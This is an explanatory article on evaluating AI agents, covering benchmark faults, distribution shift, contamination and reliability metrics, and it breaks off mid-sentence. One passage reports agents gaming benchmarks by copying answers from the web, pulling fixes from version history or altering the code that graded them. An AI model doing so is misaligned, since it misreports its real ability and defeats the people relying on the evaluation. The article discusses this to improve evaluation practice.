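# Evaluating AI agents under uncertainty and distribution shift, and whether their decisions match human judgement

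## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools and acting on an environment. While a chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, an agent can also look up the order, apply the policy, pay the refund and write to the customer. Before relying on an agent for such work, developers and buyers usually test it on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks. The benchmark score measures how well the agent did on those tasks. In use, requests are vaguer, conditions change, and the people affected may disagree about the right decision, so an agent with a high score can still be a poor one to rely on.

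Experts disagree about what counts as an agent. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, summarise a workshop at which some definitions were based on tool use, others on perceiving, planning and acting, and others on continual learning. They suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. That is enough for testing, since the evaluator needs to know what a system can do and where it fails, whether or not people call it an agent.

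### What goes into a score

An agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats a test of an agent as a test of both together. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) adds that the score also reflects the prompt format, the model's settings and the starting state of the environment. Changing any of these factors can change the score even when the model stays the same.

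Most published scores come from static benchmarks, which have a fixed set of tasks, a fixed environment and a fixed rule for marking success. The grader that applies this rule may be a program, a person or another AI model. The score depends heavily on what the grader checks. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the conversation would pass the agent.

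A score is then a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is the share of the test that one type of task makes up, and s is the agent's success rate on that type under the test's conditions and the grader's rule. The benchmark's builders chose the shares, the conditions and the rule. Changing the rule alone can change a result substantially. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) corrected the scorer of one tax benchmark, and acceptance of the same answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

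The mix of tasks in agent benchmarks seldom matches the mix in real work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks onto the US government's catalogue of occupations. An AI model did the mapping and agreed with two human annotators about 90% of the time. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By the same analysis, management work is 88% digital but supplies 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but supplies 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, because benchmark builders favour work that is easy to state and check.

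Benchmarks built for a single trade also have their own mix of cases. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a customer-service test of 132 cases. The agent must approve or refuse by rule in 71 of them and escalate in 34, which means handing the decision to a person instead of acting. The remaining 27 involve customers who misremember facts, identity checks, and customers who may or may not keep pushing. About a quarter of the score therefore depends on escalation, so a shop that escalates one request in fifty would learn little from the total. *PersonaChatBench* limits its claims about the scores to these 132 cases.

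### A refund agent and its three scores

A hypothetical online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each request, checks the order and the policy, and then approves, refuses or escalates. The retailer tests it on 200 past requests, of which 80% are simple (an unopened item, sent back in time), 15% are disputed (the customer reports damage but the courier's record shows none) and 5% are unclear (the customer writes that something is "not right" and wants it sorted out). The agent succeeds on 95% of the simple requests, 70% of the disputed ones and 40% of the unclear ones.

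Then the retailer adds an online form for simple returns. The requests that still reach the agent are now 50% simple, 30% disputed and 20% unclear. Some months later, the retailer changes its policy on damage claims. The agent often keeps applying the old policy, so its success on disputed requests drops to 50%.

| Situation | Simple | Disputed | Unclear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% × 95% = 76.0 | 15% × 70% = 10.5 | 5% × 40% = 2.0 | 88.5% |
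| Live mix | 50% × 95% = 47.5 | 30% × 70% = 21.0 | 20% × 40% = 8.0 | 76.5% |
| Live mix, new policy | 50% × 95% = 47.5 | 30% × 50% = 15.0 | 20% × 40% = 8.0 | 70.5% |

The score fell by the first 12 points even though the agent hadn't become worse at anything. The policy change lowered it by another 6 points. On the test's own mix of requests, the policy change would have lowered the score by only 3 points, because disputed requests have half the weight there, and that drop would appear only if somebody had rewritten the answer key. The agent still scores 88.5% against the old key, and a better agent that had learned the new policy would lose marks for following it.

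Reporting success by type of request is an easy partial remedy, since anyone who knows the live mix can then recalculate the overall success rate. But only 10 of the 200 test requests were unclear, and the agent got 4 of them right, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Because unclear requests make up a fifth of the live mix, this uncertainty alone could put the 76.5% estimate off by around five points either way. The calculation also assumes that live requests of each type are as hard as those in the test.

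An ordinary margin of error does not cover any of this. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider margins because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. For the refund test, the margin runs from about 84% to 93%, and the live score of 76.5% is well below it. The margin allows only for chance in drawing questions from one population, and the retailer now faces a different one.

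### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, set out the usual statistical terms, with X for the case and Y for the right answer. In covariate shift, the distribution of cases, P(X), changes, but the distribution of right answers for a given case, P(Y | X), stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes, as when a larger share of customers deserve a refund. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same case has a different right answer. To someone testing an agent, covariate shift and label shift both appear as a changed mix of cases.

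The mix of prompts that real users send does change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted real chatbot prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 by date, user group and region. They found clear differences on all three, and the differences between regions were much larger than those between periods. They then trained small models on one slice of the data and tested them on another. These models lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons against a rival trained on data that matched the test slice. Two equally good models would each lose somewhat under half of their comparisons, because some would be ties, so the effect of the shift is the difference between that share and 73%, not a 73-point fall in performance. Large general-purpose models may well be less affected, because their training data is much broader.

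A change in the right answer is harder to notice because the requests look the same as before. *PolicyBank* (2026) builds a test of such changes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In one retail task, a customer has received a broken chair and wants to exchange it for an identical one. The written policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product, but the benchmark's answer key allows this exchange. *PolicyBank* treats such mismatches as policy updates and follows each with related tasks to test whether the agent applies the new interpretation to them.

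Change over time is a different sort of category because it describes how a shift happens. The mix of cases may drift with the seasons while policies change overnight, and in practice the two occur together. Holzinger and Colletti measure change over time with a grid that has one row for each training cut-off and one column for each earlier or later test period. A static benchmark fills only one cell. In their experiments on portraits, reviews and abstracts, the models that were most accurate within their own period also tended to lose accuracy fastest. Those models were classifiers, so the pattern may not hold for agents, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent with a high score will lose accuracy slowly.

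*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's actions change its environment, which creates feedback loops, and that the outside tools it calls change as well. If the refund agent approves damage claims too readily and customers find out, the share of doubtful damage claims will rise, and a fixed set of past requests can't capture that effect.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A shift can leave every single request perfectly clear. Uncertainty concerns the single request, and it has four sources that call for different responses.

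Facts may be missing. For example, the refund agent may lack the parcel's arrival date, which it can look up or ask for. Instructions may be unclear. If the policy offers refunds for faults reported "within a reasonable time", checking the order will not settle whether five weeks qualifies, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide. The agent may also be inconsistent, approving a request on one run and refusing the identical request on the next. Finally, people may disagree about what is right even when they have all the facts and a clear policy, and more facts or more runs will not resolve that disagreement.

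Xiao and Cai call a decision underdetermined when the policy, question and case that the model can see leave its outcome open. In ShARC, a benchmark of questions about rules, they found two records with identical visible inputs. The answer key gives "No" for one and a request for clarification for the other. The records are distinguished only by an annotation hidden from the model, so its score on them reflects luck.

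The standard advice for avoiding such trouble, which Anthropic gives, is to use tasks on which two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an attempt passed. This makes measurement clean, but if the retailer drops every request on which its staff split, the test loses much of the disputed work and the score rises for reasons unrelated to the agent. The disputed requests need a different marking method.

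### What people would choose, what they would accept, and what is correct

A human-aligned decision is one that the people whose judgement counts would make, or would accept, given the same information. Making and accepting are separate standards. An evaluator can test the first by giving staff the request without the agent's answer and comparing their choices with the agent's. For the second, the evaluator shows staff what the agent did and asks whether they would let it stand. A staff member who would have offered half the money back may still accept a replacement, so an agent can do badly on matching and well on acceptance.

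Matching human decisions also does not guarantee that people will accept an agent. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes an AI advisor that reaches the decision a person's values favour from one that reasons from those values. Shared reasoning mattered particularly when people wanted advice, but neither shared reasoning nor agreement on the decision was enough by itself to make them willing to delegate.

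"What people would choose" also needs a precise definition. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked language models what was morally right, what people would do, and what the models themselves would decide. The models' decisions followed their view of what was right and departed from their predictions of human behaviour. Asking a model to predict the staff's choice therefore does not tell an evaluator what the model will do with a live request. A survey in *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI that mirrors human reasoning, asks people how much they would want a self-driving car's AI to decide as they would with enough time and information, and separately how much they would want it to correct errors they are prone to. Where a person would err, correcting the error conflicts with matching what that person would actually do.

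Neither standard is the same as being correct. In rule-governed work, "correct" usually means the outcome the policy prescribes, and *PersonaChatBench* uses the word this way. Suppose the refund policy counts 30 days from delivery, but the staff habitually count from the order date. An agent that copies them will match human judgement but be wrong. A hurried supervisor may accept the same mistake if the explanation sounds plausible. Conversely, if the retailer's own warehouse caused the delay, a refusal that follows the policy exactly may be one that hardly any staff would make or defend.

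Sometimes the people affected by an agent's decision want different things. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic says the result was better for the customer than the expected answer, but the airline might have objected, so someone has to decide whose judgement counts before the grading starts.

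### How rarely evaluations combine the two

Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, screened 138 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025, and kept 84. Technical measures such as task success or speed appeared in 83% of those 84, safety and governance measures in 53%, human-centred measures such as trust or usability in 30%, and economic measures in 30%. Only 15% used both technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed an agent over time.

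Half of the papers that looked at people's experience reported no technical result. The 15% figure probably makes the situation look better than it is, because a paper needed only one qualifying measure to count, and an AI model's simulation of user ratings counted as human-centred. A trust survey also does not show whether staff would have made the same decisions as the agent. The paper's separate figures for academic and industry work (96% and 87% technical) are inconsistent with its 83% total, which is a reason to treat all its percentages as approximate.

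*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a newer review, found a similar shortage of work on change over time. Of its 262 papers on validating agents, about 14 deal mainly with this topic, again roughly 5%. It attributes the shortage largely to the field's recent growth.

### The order of the work

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from January 2026, divides the job into three stages: define the objectives and choose benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report. The draft covers automated benchmarks only. For an agent whose decisions people have to live with, the work runs to more steps:

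1. Decide what the result is for and whose judgement counts, then check the benchmark's tasks, answer key and grader.
2. Repeat the runs, and vary the wording, the tools and other conditions.
3. Try the agent in environments that change and on tasks it has not seen.
4. Compare its stated confidence with its actual success, and score its choices to act, ask or escalate.
5. Collect human judgements, check any AI grader against them, and measure how closely the agent's decisions agree with them.
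6. Compare the test results with what happens in real use.

The benchmark is checked first, since a faulty answer key makes every later score unreliable. Real use comes last because mistakes there affect customers. Anthropic advises turning the failures that users report into new test tasks for the next round.

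## Checking the benchmark before trusting its score

A benchmark can mislead even when its mix of tasks matches the agent's future work, because its tasks or its grader may be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

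Reading every task is slow work for people, so AI models now do some of it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI auditor that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 25.7% of them, and in 20.6% of the tasks that involve agents and tools. These figures are rough, because the auditor misses some faults and raises some false alarms. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently listed. Its other ten findings were a mixture of false alarms and real faults that the maintainers had missed.

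### Do the tasks state what the grader demands?

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails until the bug is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is just as good. OpenAI knew about this problem when it built the benchmark in 2024. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

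That review missed many faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a new review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one problem involves making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the problem description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that weren't in the description. One such problem comes from a fix for three separate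 bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other faults.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI reviewed. OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, and a faulty test is a common reason for failing. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty, so by these reviewers' judgement the overall rate is at least 16.4%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier estimated the rate at 5% to 10%, after examining 40 problems that none of five leading agents had solved and judging 14 of them invalid. Both reviews looked at hard problems from the same benchmark, yet reviewers found fault with 35% in one and 59% in the other, which suggests that judgements of whether a test is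 fair depend a lot on who reviews it and how closely.

The refund agent's test could have the same faults. Suppose the policy allows a refund to the customer's card or, if the customer agrees, as store credit. A grader that accepts only card refunds is too narrow, and one that also requires a note in the customer's file, which the instructions don't mention, is too wide. The retailer can catch both faults by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the answer key to handle the requests using only the instructions, then running the colleague's decisions through the grader.

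### Does the grader accept every valid solution?

Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. In τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, the agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy, and the grader compares the final state of the database with the state in the key. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found several answers that break the airline's own policy. One requires the agent to send a $150 certificate to a customer with a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither. Another task accepts only one order of steps for editing a booking, although several are valid. The paper also found the instructions for 31 of the 50 tasks too vague.

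After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answer keys and made the instructions more complete, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. Clearer instructions also make a task easier, so the corrected keys probably explain only part of the increase. Whether a mismatch is an error can depend on interpretation. *SABER* corrects a retail answer that allows an exchange for an identical item, but *PolicyBank* treats that kind of mismatch as a policy update.

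Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found 25 faulty airline tasks: nine with answer keys that contradict the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors. They scored 13 models by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on all five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies about 1.6% on the faulty ones, so the faulty half of the benchmark counted almost entirely as failures.

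The two audits agree on 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas two audits that flagged the same numbers of tasks at random would agree on about 25. Even so, careful reviewers differed on nine tasks. Kirgis and colleagues also tried two AI models as auditors. The models caught 92% and 96% of the tasks that people had judged faulty, but between a quarter and a third of their flags fell on tasks that people had judged sound. An AI audit is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist of suspect tasks than for deciding which ones to drop. According to the wiki page *τ-bench* on systems-analysis.ru, the benchmark's maintainers issued corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original version as outdated, so a τ-bench score is hard to interpret unless readers know which version it came from.

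### Does the grader reject bad solutions?

OpenAI started its audit from problems that a model often failed, and Kirgis and colleagues told their AI auditors to consider only failed runs. An audit of failures can find good work that the grader marked wrong, but not bad work that the grader marked right.

Some benchmarks give agents credit for tasks they haven't completed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, ahead of a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, so the expected result is an unchanged database. The grader can't distinguish an agent that understood the policy from one that never read it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, incomplete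 checks overstated success by 31 percentage points. Even when a test is sound, work that passes it may not be what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers turned down code that had passed the tests.

More capable agents can also find shortcuts that the builders did not foresee. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents copied answers from the web, found the finished fix in a project's version history, or altered the code that graded them. They argue that evaluators should therefore read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the agent did, even when an agent succeeds. Their reason is that a benchmark is meant to predict behaviour in use, and a success that depends on a shortcut found only in the test does not predict it. Long logs take a lot of effort to read, and AI models used to read them make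 mistakes, but the do-nothing result suggests that even a check that takes very little effort finds many problems.

The retailer could start by running agents that ought to fail, such as one that approves every request. If 130 of its 200 past requests ended in a refund, that agent would score 65% without using any judgement. The refund agent's 88.5% is then more useful when read as a 23.5-point improvement on that score.

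### Has the model seen the answers?

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or solutions have reached the model before the evaluation, usually through training data. SWE-bench Verified is at high risk of contamination because its projects are public and popular. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't require. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the approximate software release that introduced it.

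OpenAI then searched systematically for memorised solutions. It gave GPT-5 each problem's identifier, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 could then question each of three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. After each turn, an AI judge rated how much new detail about the problem the answer contained. A second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the details away in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

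OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how much it added to scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both with four other models. Experts revealed each problem bit by bit and watched for details that the model could not have got from the prompt. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the problems, and on more than 18% it recalled the fix or the tests themselves. The rest of the recall was weaker, such as the name of the right file, which a model can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere.

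To measure the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, all without changing what the program does. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop. Memory of the original projects is a likelier explanation than the disguise making the work harder, because the same disguise did not lower scores on problems newer than the models, although the agents did need more steps. Still, most of the score does not seem to have depended on familiar names and layouts.

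Contamination can affect comparisons between models as well as their individual scores, because some models have memorised more than others. *E2E-SWE* (2026) asks agents to build whole programs from a specification and measures how much of their code also appears in the original programs, counting matching runs of 12 tokens (roughly, words and symbols). More than half of the code matched on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks for three recent Anthropic models, but on none for eight other models. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening another benchmark, SWE-bench, and excluding problems that showed signs of memorisation.

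Answers can also leak through the scaffold. In December 2025 a Princeton group removed one agent's results from its HAL leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained test tasks. The refund agent could easily have the same fault if someone picked the examples in its instructions from the same set of past requests as the test.

### A replacement with faults of its own

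When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer, more realistic tasks and showed less contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

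An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent review of every task, found 15% to 24% unsolvable as written, which is a narrower category than broken.

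This audit again found narrow and wide tests, along with misleading prompts. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the prompt specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two. The audit also looked for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

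The top score of 80.3% is surprisingly high given these numbers. An agent with that score fails about 144 tasks, so if 200 are broken, it passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Tests that are too lenient explain only about 30 of those passes. On the engineers' figures, it passed at least 105 broken tasks, of which lenient tests explain about 69. Either way, agents passed some tasks whose tests are too strict or whose prompts omit or misstate what the tests require. They may have guessed well, remembered the original solution or looked it up. There is direct evidence that some looked it up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

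### How much of the score comes from the scaffold?

A score can also change substantially even when the tasks are sound. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Brand and Denain at the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a more extreme case, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between models that developers advertise.

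How an evaluator connects to the model also affects the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Some hosting services cut answers short or return errors, which a careless evaluator will count as the model's failures. Evaluators also don't always run the whole test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of technical trouble.

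Epoch AI advises using one standard scaffold to compare models and the best available product to find out what a model can do. The retailer will run one particular scaffold in its shop, so it should test that one and use published scores to decide which models to try.

### How large is the sampling error?

Even a perfect benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

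SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 80% on 26 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 26) = 0.078, so the interval is roughly plus or minus 15 points. Twenty-six is the number of airline tasks left in Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* after the group removed the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues had found faulty. Cleaning a benchmark makes its score fairer but also less precise.

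| Number of tasks | Example | 95% margin at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | τ-bench airline, cleaned | ±15.4 points |
| 50 | τ-bench airline, original | ±11.1 points |
| 200 | The refund test | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | ±3.5 points |
| 731 | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | ±2.9 points |

The simple formula works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. An agent that passes all 26 tasks would get a margin of zero, which is absurd. Wilson's interval handles these cases better:

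(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 80% on 26 tasks it runs from about 61% to 91%.

The top three scores on Princeton's cleaned tasks, 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%, are too close to rank the agents. Each score is an average over five runs per task, but repeating runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 26 tasks. For the top agent, the published consistency score implies a margin of error of about 11 points. Benchmarks that run each task only once are also more exposed to chance variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the evaluator picked.

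Comparing two agents on the same tasks gives a more precise answer than comparing their separate margins of error. Only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails contribute to the lead. If agent A alone passes b of n tasks and agent B alone passes c, then A leads by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. For example, if A alone passes 40 out of 500 tasks and B alone passes 20, A leads by 4 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If the agents instead scored around 80% on separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin on the difference would be about 5 points, too wide to establish that a 4-point lead was real.

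Adding tasks to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't fix wrong answer keys or memorised solutions, so a benchmark with 10,000 tasks and a bad grader gives a precise but inaccurate score.

### What a flawed benchmark still shows

If a share f of the tasks is faulty, the score is

S = (1 − f)a + fb

where a is the agent's pass rate on the sound tasks and b is its pass rate on the faulty ones. Nobody may know b, but it has to lie between 0% and 100%, and that limits a. On SWE-Bench Pro, take the engineers' higher figure for f, 34.1%. The early score of 23.3% means that the agent passed at most 35% of the sound tasks, even if it failed every faulty one. The later score of 80.3% means at least 70% of the sound tasks, even if the agent passed every faulty one. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months, and the broken tasks can't explain the whole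 rise. Copied or memorised solutions to the sound tasks could still explain part of it.

By the same calculation, the benchmark is too imprecise to tell us much about the current level, which could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Small gaps between leading agents are even less informative. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that their auditor had flagged, the ranking of models changed, and average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On balance, the defects in both benchmarks had made agents look worse than they were. Agents' scores are often too low, although people who distrust benchmarks tend to assume that scores are too high.

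Faulty tasks can also make an agent look overconfident, because the answer key may mark it wrong when it is confident in a correct answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy and the match between confidence and success improved markedly when agents were tested on the cleaned airline tasks instead of the originals. Consistency from one run to the next did not reliably improve, so bad tasks are not the main reason agents succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

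## Repeating runs and varying the conditions

An agent that passes a well-designed test may fail it an hour later. Some of this variation comes from the random sampling a model uses to choose its words, which developers control with a setting called temperature. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation, because servers group requests differently from moment to moment, which can cause small rounding differences that change the model's choice of word. In use, customers also phrase the same request in different ways, and tools fail. A single run under one set of conditions can't show how much an agent's results vary for these reasons.

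Rabanser and colleagues published a detailed protocol for measuring reliability. They took four requirements for a reliable system from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Consistency means behaving the same way when conditions stay the same, robustness means continuing to work well when they change, predictability means that failures can be anticipated, and safety means that failures do limited harm.

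### The protocol

The study used two benchmarks. One is the validation set of GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other is the set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after the removal of the faulty ones. For each model and benchmark, the protocol has five steps:

1. Run every task five times with nothing changed, at temperature zero where the model allows it.
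2. Run five paraphrases of every task. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals.
3. Inject a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults, server errors 25%, refusals for too many requests 20% and network failures 15%. The rest are incomplete, garbled or empty replies.
4. Change the format of the tools and their data but not the meaning. For example, `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
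5. Check the logs for broken constraints. GPT-4o reads each log and looks for problems such as wrong refund amounts, skipped identity checks and bookings changed without the customer's consent, then rates how serious each one is.

The agent also rates its own confidence after each task, which provides the data on predictability.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds on a given task in a single attempt. Two measures describe k attempts, and both are averages over all tasks:

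pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where somebody can pick the best of several drafts. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, which suits the refund agent because each customer gets only one attempt. If c of n runs of a task succeed, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

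An agent can solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a desktop computer. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% on all ten attempts. On roughly 42% of the tasks, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

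Rabanser and colleagues add a measure called outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that handles a refund request correctly in three of five runs scores 0.04 on that request.

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of tasks on average. The steady agent solves the same tasks on every run, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on any run.

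| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| Average consistency measured from five runs | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The retailer could use the steady agent by learning which kinds of request it gets wrong and sending those to staff. This wouldn't work with the erratic agent, because its errors aren't confined to particular kinds of request, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers. However, the erratic agent has the higher pass@5, so a developer who reports only the best of five attempts would rank it first.

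Outcome consistency depends only on whether each attempt passed. An agent that wrongly refuses a request on Monday and wrongly escalates it on Tuesday counts as perfectly consistent, so the retailer should also compare the agent's decisions.

### What five runs can show

The last row of the table differs from the one above it because a few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. By chance, five runs of the erratic agent will often all succeed, and the formula then gives the task a perfect 1. If the true consistency is C and the evaluator makes K runs, the measured score is on average

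C + (1 − C)/K

For the erratic agent, that is 0.36 + 0.64/5 = 0.488. An agent that passes every task exactly half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0. The evaluator can remove the bias by solving the formula for C, which gives C = (K × measured score − 1)/(K − 1).

The study's first public version had a different error in this measure. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula used a variance estimate that was too large for the purpose. Every task with mixed results scored below zero, and the program then changed that score to zero. The old overall score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The corrected formula gives partial credit for mixed results, so old and new figures aren't comparable. The old figures include the 30% to 75% range that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*,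 a post about the first version.

The study measures two other kinds of consistency. Trajectory consistency compares how often the agent uses each type of action, and in what order, across runs. Resource consistency measures how much time and cost vary among successful runs. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, trajectories and resources equally.

### Scoring robustness and harm

For faults, changed formats and paraphrases, the study uses the same ratio:

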